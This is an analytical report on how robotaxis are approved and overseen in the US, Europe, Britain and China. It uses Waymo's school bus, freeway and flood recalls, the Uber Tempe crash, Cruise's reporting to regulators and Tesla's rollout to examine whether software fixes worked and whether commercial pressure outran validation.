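In China, permission comes mainly from cities. Shenzhen, Beijing, Wuhan and others have their own rules. A company typically moves from supervised tests to driverless tests and then to paid service, and local officials approve each step. A permit for one city doesn't automatically apply in another.

The transport ministry's December 2023 national guidelines allow taxis with nobody aboard if the city agrees, but require at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. That implies much closer supervision than Waymo's remote assistants provide. National ministries also run a pilot program for approving automated vehicles and have been drafting a mandatory safety standard. Without official crash data, outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works.

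### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who supplies the evidence | Who checks it before launch | What the public can see | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Company certifies its equipment | Nobody, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Crash reports, exemption decisions, recalls | Investigation, recall, fines |
| California | Company: test data, description of safety case, passenger plan | DMV, with outside experts if it wishes; utilities commission for the passenger plan | Test and service reports with redactions; commission rulings | Restriction, suspension or loss of permit |
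| Texas | Company: written statement and emergency plan | State DMV, mainly on paper | Federal crash reports; Austin's incident database | Restriction or loss of authorization |
| Arizona | Company: written statement and police plan | State transportation department, on paper | Federal crash reports | State can halt operations |
| Britain (not fully in force) | Company | National government; local consent for taxi pilots | Annual government report on performance | Fines, suspension, prosecution for false safety information |
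| European Union | Manufacturer | National approval authority | Little of the manufacturer's file | Withdrawal of approval, recall, fines |
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | Manufacturer: safety case and test results | Approval authority of a participating country | Depends on the country | Withdrawal of approval |
| China | Company: test results | City authorities; ministries in the national pilot | No official crash data | Suspension or loss of city permit |

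The company supplies the evidence in every row of the table, so the quality of an approval depends on the people who review that evidence. California's freeway ban also suggests that even relatively strict regulators need the power to act after a service launches.

Waymo's crash record can't show which regime works best, because the company used its own readiness review everywhere. In the IIHS study, its largest reduction in crashes was in Phoenix, where the state checks very little. The rules matter more for a company with less experience or a weaker review. Tesla can run driverless taxis in Austin based on a written statement. To offer the same service in San Francisco, it would have to drive 100,000 test miles, half of them with nobody at the wheel, and persuade the DMV with a safety case.

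## After launch: finding failures and correcting them

A regulator approving a service can review only what was known before launch. Once the cars carry the public, they meet situations that nobody tested. Safety then depends on how soon someone notices a fault and whether the correction works.

The process usually begins when a company, passenger, police officer or camera records an incident. NHTSA learns of it from a crash report or the news and may open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. If the company or the agency decides the vehicles have a safety defect, the company files a recall and changes the software. Someone then has to check that the change worked. If the failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Meanwhile, a state can restrict where the cars drive.

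Waymo owns its cars and carries out a recall like this by sending them new software, sometimes before it files the recall, so no car goes back to a dealer. The filing is still useful because the company has to describe the defect and give a dated account of what it did. Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that Waymo had made six recalls by June 2026. Three concerned school buses, floods and freeway construction. The others dealt with towed vehicles and with low-speed collisions with things like gates and utility poles.

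The process has a gap at the start. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but this requirement doesn't cover a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. On September 22, 2025, in Atlanta, a Waymo with no safety driver stopped for one and then drove around it. The car passed close to children who were getting off, then went by the extended stop arm on the other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on October 17 because of media reports. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

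Waymo traced the fault to a single software release, dated August 20, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release the software sometimes wrongly classed a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on.

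Engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in these events. On October 30 a company safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

The school district in Austin was not reassured. In a November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one violation, a Waymo passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and while he or she was still in the road.

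Five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. The 13-day rollout began that day, so some of the cars involved may not have had the updates yet. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the five violations don't prove that the new software failed.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses carry students. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but refused to suspend service, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

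In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transportation director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. The total had reached 24 by mid-January.

A remote assistant's mistake caused at least one of the later violations. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident in Austin on January 12. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with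 human drivers also passed the bus.

Waymo's November fix could not have prevented this, because it dealt with a different cause. The car had stopped correctly, but a person gave it the wrong answer. A recall can therefore correct the fault it describes while the dangerous behavior continues for another reason. One safeguard would be to keep the car stopped whenever its sensors show a possible stop arm, unless a second agent confirms it can go.

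On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's own vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

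A recall query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The NTSB is investigating separately. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

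### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put what it called "operational mitigations" in place.

These did not solve the problem. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

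SFist (2026) reported that a passenger who posted video from a Bay Area freeway that week said his car had sped through construction trucks while police chased it. Waymo paused freeway service on May 19. It said its cars safely got through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure is hard to apply to freeways because most of those zones may have been on city streets, where the cars drive more slowly and closures look different.

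Waymo's Safety Board decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The affected software went back to March 2022, so this fault, unlike the school bus one, didn't come from a recent change. It had probably been there for years and became apparent when the cars drove more on freeways.

The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated all its driverless vehicles by June 29.

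On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment present, and said they had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order applies to paid service and driverless testing. Waymo can still test there with a trained specialist in the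 car.

Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply, to "evaluate our performance", as Paoletto reported. That was sensible, because the cars run the same software in every state. The company called the episodes largely isolated, but that is hard to accept after similar failures in April, May and November, with two rounds of corrections in between.

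To return, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date, and by early December neither side had announced a return.

### Floods, a child in the road and another company's crashes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. That day Waymo restricted driving when and where flooding was more likely, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

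The restriction kept cars away from floods but did not change how they would respond to one. Its effectiveness therefore depended on how well Waymo could predict flooding. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. Two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and, SFist reported, problems with cars driving into flooded areas.

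In the Santa Monica crash in January, by contrast, the car may not have broken any rule. A child ran from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during morning drop-off, and a Waymo that had been traveling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

When a Waymo car struck a child near a school, the company told NHTSA the same day. Five days later, the agency opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough given the time, the place and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Judging a software change requires first deciding how slowly a careful driver would have gone.

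Avride, a smaller company that works with Uber, had problems even with safety monitors in the driver's seat. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which caused a minor injury. The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, reports that Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones and hit objects partly blocking the lane. Avride said its incidents per mile had fallen steadily.

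In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because they might change lanes, merge or veer without leaving enough room. The investigation also covers other behavior. A car that no longer cuts in front of others could still run into a stopped truck, so anyone checking Avride's update should count each kind of crash separately.

### Why a fleet with few crashes can keep breaking a rule

In Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Over part of the same period, its cars there kept illegally passing school buses. Both can be true because very few illegal passes end in a collision. Suppose one pass in 1,000 hit a child. At 1.5 passes a week, a 36-week school year would have 54 passes, and Waymo's cars in Austin would hit a child about once every 19 years. That would barely change the crash rate, but parents would still expect the fault to be fixed.

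Twenty-four passes without a collision show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in eight would end in a collision, not that each pass was safe.

Human drivers also break this rule. Cameras on Austin's 519 school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 190 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week were less than 1% of the total, but its share of the driving was smaller still. Its cars averaged about 260,000 miles a week in Austin between the start of 2025 and June 2026, which is about 0.14% of the 186 million miles a week that Austin's roughly one million residents would cover if they drove as much as other Americans.

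On those figures, Waymo's cars passed school buses about five times as often per mile as human drivers. The estimate is rough, because the district and the city have different boundaries and people do much of their driving on freeways, where school buses don't stop. Even if freeways accounted for half of the human miles, Waymo's rate would be more than twice as high. So during those months Waymo was probably much safer than human drivers on injuries in general but worse at stopping for school buses.

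### When one error affects the whole fleet

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars run the same software. If one car misreads a closure sign, the others that reach it are likely to misread it too. That is probably why five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another.

A shared flaw does the most harm when something triggers it in many places at once. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's remote staff had to help a great many cars at the same time, when they could easily have helped one. Apollo Go's shutdown in Wuhan in April 2026 apparently came from a failure in the service itself. Independent drivers would be very unlikely to all fail at once.

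Installing new software on a few cars first can limit the damage from a fault, but only if the fault appears early. Waymo dated the release with the school bus fault August 20 and deployed it broadly in mid-September, but the first event it later linked to the fault happened on September 22. A small group of cars may not have encountered enough school buses to reveal the fault. When a change affects a rare situation, the company would need to keep the first group small until those cars had encountered the situation many times, or recreate it on a track.

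Sharing software also makes correction faster. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 13 days, whereas human drivers have to be persuaded one at a time. After Austin's schools installed cameras and began issuing citations, illegal passes by all drivers fell from at least 10,000 a year to about 7,000. Waymo's speed is an advantage only if the new software is right, because a bad update reaches every car just as quickly.

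Operators could also use one car's failure to protect the rest of the fleet. Once a car enters a construction closure, staff could block that stretch of road for every other car within minutes. This wouldn't fix the fault, but it could prevent other cars from making the same mistake at the same place.

### How to tell whether a fix has worked

Engineers usually begin by replaying the original failures with the corrected software. A pass shows only that it handles the cases they already had.

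A staged test adds new cases, but often too few. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 500, a test with 100 stops has an 82% chance of showing no violation. The four-hour test in Austin could therefore have shown no violations and still missed a fault that was causing them every week. It also took place in a parking lot, without the traffic of a real street.

The most useful check compares the failure rate before and after the fix, where the rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times the cars could have failed. For school buses, the cars could have failed each time a Waymo met a stopped bus with its signals on. The figures below are invented, but the periods roughly match the school weeks before and after Waymo's November 2025 fix.

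| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 35 |
| Stopped buses met per week | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Stopped buses met in total | 9,000 | 52,500 |
| Illegal passes | 20 | 30 |
| Illegal passes per 1,000 buses | 2.2 | 0.6 |

In this example, 60% of the violations happened after the fix, yet the rate fell by 74%. Allowing for chance, the true reduction would be between 55% and 85%. NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after Waymo's fix is therefore compatible with a large improvement. However, the fix didn't end the violations, so it would not meet a requirement that cars never pass a stopped school bus.

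Changes in detection can distort the comparison. If more schools install cameras after the news coverage, the number of recorded violations can rise even as the cars improve. A company can also reduce violations by routing its cars away from schools in the morning. That protects children but doesn't correct the fault, so the violations will resume when the cars return.

Real counts are often too small to show whether a fix worked. Austin's schools counted 19 violations by November 20, 2025, and 24 by mid-January. If three of the eight weeks in between were holidays, there were five violations in five school weeks, or one a week, down from 1.5. But even at the old rate, a five-week period would have five or fewer violations about 24% of the time, so these counts don't show whether the November fix helped.

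Waymo's claim of no citations since March is much stronger evidence, if correct. By the 3/r rule, 20 school weeks without a violation would show that the Austin rate had fallen by at least 90%. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Citations should track violations fairly well in Austin, where every bus has a camera, but less well where buses have none.

Waymo and NHTSA could both be right. The violations may have continued through the winter and stopped in the spring, which would mean the November remedy was inadequate and a later change solved the problem. NHTSA could settle this by publishing monthly incident counts.

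The freeway incidents need more care because several cars failed together. The next table compares the roughly 27 weeks from launch to the May pause with the 19 weeks between Waymo's return to freeways and the Burlingame incident. It includes only the construction-zone entries that Waymo or the DMV has described.

| What is counted | Before the pause | After the return | Expected after the return at the old rate | Chance of a result this low if nothing improved |
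|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that entered a construction zone | 13 | 3 | 9.1 | 2% |
| Days on which any car did so | 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 38% |

The number of days on which cars failed provides almost no evidence that the June fix helped. The fix looks effective if we count cars instead, but cars that failed on the same day probably failed for the same reason, so days are the better guide. A proper comparison would also adjust for how many freeway miles the cars drove, which neither row does.

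Waymo had been having about one bad day every nine weeks, so it would have needed about 27 weeks without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. It can't collect that evidence while its driverless cars are off the freeways. But it can send cars with specialists aboard to as many closures as possible and record what the software would have done at each one. Three hundred different closures without a wrong entry would show a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 would show a rate below 0.1%. The closures would have to vary in layout, signs and lighting.

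## Whether commercial pressure has outrun validation

Waymo went back to freeways in June 2026 and had to leave them again in November. Its June corrections were evidently inadequate, but engineers can misjudge a fix without anyone hurrying them. Blaming commercial pressure requires evidence of how the company made its decision. Any of these would count:

- The company launched or expanded against the advice of its own safety staff.
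- It removed a safeguard to save time or money.
- It set a launch date before it had the evidence, then kept to the date without it.
- It withheld information from a regulator to keep its permit or avoid restrictions.

A failure after launch isn't enough by itself. Nor is a missed deadline, which may mean that the company waited for better evidence.

Most of the relevant evidence is in internal emails, meeting notes and test results. Outsiders have seen a good deal of it for Uber and Cruise because investigators and reporters looked for it after people were badly hurt. Much less has come out about Tesla and Waymo, so the lack of damaging documents about them is only mildly reassuring.

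### What makes companies hurry, and what holds them back

A robotaxi company spends heavily for years before fares cover its costs. Business Insider reported in 2018 that Uber's self-driving unit was spending $600 million a year. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo now loses more than that in a month. Investors want progress, which usually means more cities and more rides. General Motors told shareholders that Cruise aimed to deliver its service "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric", according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) made public.

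Pay can add to the pressure. Former Uber engineers told Business Insider that the company's self-driving unit gave large bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had ended them. Companies also compete to enter cities first, because the first to arrive can sign up riders, secure depots and start building a local driving record.

But a serious crash can cost a company far more than a delay. The company may have to compensate victims, and may lose its permit and passengers. Other companies suffer too, since many people don't distinguish one robotaxi from another. Criminal law has been a weaker restraint so far. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company but did charge the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

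A simple model with invented figures shows how competition can make even a careful company hurry. Two companies must each decide whether to launch now or wait three months for more test results. Waiting costs $50 million in running expenses. If only one company waits, it also loses $150 million of business to its rival. Launching early adds a 5% chance of a failure that would cost the company $3 billion, an expected cost of $150 million.

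| | Rival waits | Rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | Loses $50 million | Loses $200 million |
| Company launches early | Breaks even | Loses $150 million |

Each company is $50 million better off launching early, whatever its rival does. But if both launch early, each loses $150 million, compared with only $50 million if both wait.

In this example, waiting becomes the better choice once a failure would cost more than $4 billion, because its expected cost then exceeds $200 million. A regulator could raise the cost of failure with tougher penalties, or make both companies wait so that neither gains business from the other. A financially weak company needs closer attention because it can't lose more than it has. If it is worth only $500 million, its expected loss from the same failure is $25 million, so it would launch early even without a rival.

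The model leaves out injuries to the public, which strengthen the case for waiting, and any injuries that an earlier launch would prevent, which weaken it. It also assumes that executives know the chance of failure. In practice they have to estimate it, and under pressure they may underestimate it.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo with a safety driver, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the failure to watch the road by the driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. Investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

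The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

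Uber had weakened three protections that might have made up for the software's mistakes.

| Uber's decision | Reason for it | What Uber did after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Put one person in each test car instead of two | A new tablet simplified the second person's job, and Uber could run more cars | Went back to two, with a camera that detects when the driver looks away |
| Switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other | Moved its own radar to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on |
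| Delayed hard braking for a second, and ruled it out if it could only soften a crash | False alarms could cause sudden stops | Removed the delay and allowed braking to soften a crash |

The staffing change, made about five months before the crash, is the clearest sign of commercial pressure. Uber told the investigators that the change allowed it to increase the number of test cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites New York Times reporting that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change. The remaining driver had to look away from the road at times to record events on the tablet. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the video, even though its few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in 11 months.

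Uber's braking decisions are harder to judge. Business Insider reported that in November 2017 a product manager's document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency maneuvers. Managers were also preparing a demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who they feared might close the unit. Employees told Business Insider that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress him.

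But the engineers' email gave a safety reason: they thought sudden braking or swerving could be dangerous if nearby drivers weren't paying attention, and that the safety driver should handle real emergencies. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking when that would only make a crash less severe, especially in a car that relied on one poorly supervised person.

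Uber also had a technical reason, a radar problem, for switching off Volvo's standard braking system. But it solved that problem within nine months of the crash, so it could probably have solved it earlier by giving the work more priority. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

A few days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, warned senior managers by email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". By Miller's count, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports, a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. At about the same time, according to Business Insider, a lead safety driver sent Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, a long list of complaints. Drivers particularly objected to working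 alone.

Khosrowshahi said Uber had also believed it could offer driverless rides by the end of 2018, according to Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*. Meyhofer had said the company would do so only if the cars proved safe, but the crash ended the plan before that commitment was tested.

Uber fails the test on staffing because it removed a safeguard in order to drive more. The evidence on braking is suggestive but mixed. Uber wasn't running a driverless taxi service, and it had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so the case is about unsafe testing rather than a premature launch. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes NTSB chair Robert Sumwalt as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority".

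### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise case is mainly about what the company told the authorities after its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet on October 2, 2023. Cruise and General Motors, which owned about 79% of it, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved on after hitting the woman. When a colleague asked whether she had been under it at the time, the engineer replied that he believed so. Managers discussed the dragging in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. Cruise briefed NHTSA at 10:30 and the California DMV at 11:30, and no one from the company mentioned the dragging in either meeting.

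Cruise's staff had planned to let a 45-second video showing the dragging "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel concluded that they probably did play it, or tried to, but that a poor internet connection kept the officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. NHTSA received the full video later that day and the DMV ten days later. Reporters saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

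Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators and a fixation on correcting early news reports, which had left out the hit-and-run driver. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco at the time, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Quinn Emanuel found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging, but it didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. Staff had shown the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transportation officials that same day, which suggests that Cruise wasn't trying to hide it.

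Cruise later admitted to prosecutors that it had provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Its written report to NHTSA described the crash but left out the dragging, according to Transport Topics (*Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). Claims Journal reported that Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deal to avoid prosecution.

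That admission is stronger evidence than the report Cruise commissioned, especially since Quinn Emanuel, which wrote it, hadn't interviewed any regulators. NHTSA doesn't issue operating permits, but its investigation could lead to a recall, and Cruise had a strong business interest in avoiding restrictions. Cruise fails the test on withholding information.

The fines were trivial for a company of this size. Besides the $500,000, Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 in a settlement with California's utilities commission. General Motors reported losing about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, so the three payments together equaled roughly seven hours of losses. According to CarPro, the NHTSA order also required a plan for better crash reporting.

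Losing its California permit hurt Cruise far more. The DMV suspended the permit on October 24, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere. In December it cut 24% of its staff. A year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The company gave business reasons for withdrawing, but the crash had kept Cruise from growing while Waymo expanded.

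Whether Cruise had launched too early is much less clear. Quinn Emanuel left it to engineering experts to judge the safety of the cars. Exponent, the consulting firm that analyzed the crash, didn't have time to examine every relevant part of the software. The internal investigation also didn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistants saw that evening, according to Fortune (2024).

The best evidence about the launch is a set of documents The Intercept obtained in November 2023, which indicated that Cruise knew its cars had trouble recognizing children in some situations. In one test, a car detected a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. The Intercept also described a memo according to which Cruise had begun running fewer driverless cars during the day to avoid children.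 In TheStreet's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, a Cruise spokesperson said The Intercept's article misrepresented the company's practices.

Running fewer cars by day was a precaution, but it also suggests that Cruise kept carrying the public despite a weakness it hadn't fixed. The excerpts don't show whether its safety staff considered the remaining risk acceptable or managers overruled them. Cruise's recall came a day after the article (SFist, 2023), but it corrected how the car behaved after a collision, so it doesn't confirm the claims about children.

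### Tesla's dates and its safety monitors

Elon Musk has announced dates for Tesla's robotaxis for years. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million would be on the road the following year. In January 2025 he promised a paid, unsupervised service in Austin that June. The service opened in June, but with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat. Tesla met the date by launching a less ambitious service, which was safer than launching the one Musk had promised.

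Tesla also removed the monitors more slowly than Musk had planned. Seven months passed between the first public rides without them and Bonk's report that the Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised. Musk had said before the 2025 launch that Tesla was being extremely careful about safety and might move the date. The slow rollout supports that account, although it could also mean that the software wasn't good enough to go faster.

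Musk's pay gives him a reason to expand Tesla's robotaxi service. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award of up to 12 blocks of shares. To earn each block, he must reach a target for Tesla's market value and an operating goal. One of the operating goals is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, and none concerns safety. But the shares take at least seven and a half years to vest, and a serious crash could bring down Tesla's market value, so the award gives him little reason to rush a launch by a few months.

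The evidence Tesla relied on when it removed the monitors is mostly unknown. By late July it had reported 380,000 unsupervised miles. Even if nobody had been hurt over those miles, the 3/r rule would rule out only injury-crash rates above about 2.4 times the human rate in Austin. Tesla then drove about 620,000 more miles in roughly six weeks. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) describes this as a sharp increase. James reported that the service was expanding rapidly beyond Austin.

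Tesla must therefore have based these decisions largely on supervised driving, simulation or other tests, which is normal for a new service. But it has published nothing comparable to the criteria Waymo has published for such decisions. Tesla's crash reports can't make up for this without detailed mileage.

Musk set dates before Tesla had the evidence. The public record doesn't show that Tesla then launched without that evidence, or that its safety staff objected. A dated internal recommendation to remove the monitors, with the test results attached, would do much to settle both questions.

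### Waymo's growth during its investigations

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public a month after NHTSA began investigating how its cars behave around school buses. Its June recall covered about a quarter more vehicles than its December recall. Since each covered most or all of the fleet, the fleet had probably grown by about as much in those six months. Waymo opened service in three more cities in September. If a fault keeps occurring at the same rate per mile, a growing fleet will produce more violations.

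Waymo comes closest to failing the test in Austin, where it refused the school district's request to stop driving during the hours when school buses carry students. Waymo considered its fix sufficient. Pausing for a few hours on school days while it checked the fix would have lost it some fares, but would have protected children and prevented the violations that followed, whatever their cause. Still, it isn't public whether Waymo's own safety staff recommended pausing, or whether lost revenue played any part in the decision.

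The return to freeways raises similar doubts. Waymo resumed freeway driving 37 days after stopping it and 17 days after its Safety Board decided on a recall. That is a short time to test a fix for a fault that had probably existed for years, and the November incidents showed that the testing had missed something. Waymo therefore deployed its cars before it had adequately validated how they handled freeway closures, but the cause could have been commercial pressure, overconfidence or a poor choice of tests.

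Several of Waymo's decisions went against its immediate business interest. It paused freeway service in May without waiting for an order, suspended service in flooded cities, and in November stopped using freeways even in states where California's ban doesn't apply. A company that cared only about growth would probably have kept those services running, although fear of losing more permits could have led to the same decisions.

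Waymo aims to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. Missing that target because it held cars back to correct faults would be good evidence that safety decisions can take precedence over its business plan. If it meets the target, outsiders will need to know whether it postponed any corrections to do so.

### Safeguards inside companies, and how they fail

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management, so the same person had to get the cars onto the road and decide when to keep them off it. Uber later created a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. An independent safety officer needs the power to block a launch, and the company's board, rather than the managers who want to launch, should control that officer's pay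 and dismissal.

Even a powerful safety officer needs direct access to test results and software changes, rather than relying on each team to report its own problems. One Uber engineer told Business Insider that teams didn't know when another team had disabled a feature or when a feature had failed on the test track.

Audits can fail because the company decides what the auditor examines. Quinn Emanuel had full access to Cruise's employees and documents, but its task was to examine what Cruise had told the authorities, so it did not settle whether the cars had been ready for the public. A regulator could choose the auditor and the questions instead. But an annual audit could still easily miss a decision like Uber's switch to one safety driver per car, which was in effect for only about five months before the crash. Companies should therefore have to notify the auditor before they remove a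 safeguard.

Employees often notice such changes first. US law bars vehicle makers from retaliating against workers who report safety defects. NHTSA can also pay an informant between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, but only if they exceed $1 million. Someone whose report leads to a recall without a large fine gets no reward, even if the recall prevents many injuries.

Legal protection doesn't always stop retaliation, and it can't make managers listen. One former Uber employee told Business Insider that he believed he had lost his job for raising safety concerns. Miller emailed people who could have stopped the tests, but only days before the crash. A company could require a written answer to every serious warning within a day or two, and send a copy of the warning to the safety officer, who could suspend testing in the meantime.

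Fixing launch criteria in advance makes it harder to lower them as a deadline approaches. Waymo's Safety Board approves its targets before each review, but the company doesn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed them. Waymo could file the targets confidentially with a regulator before testing begins and explain any later change. If it had done this before returning to freeways, the DMV could now check whether the cars had met the original targets and whether those targets were too low.

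Criteria can also reward the wrong behavior. Like much of the industry, Uber judged progress partly by how far its cars drove without human help. According to Business Insider, Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives", because employees might feel pressure not to take control when they should.

Publishing mileage would let outsiders see how much evidence a company had on the day it expanded. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that Uber promised in 2020 to release more safety information about its self-driving cars after the NTSB's criticism. But a company that discloses voluntarily can choose what to release and when. Tesla announced its million unsupervised miles at a Cybercab launch event, and a single total doesn't show how many of those miles were in a new city or a new vehicle.

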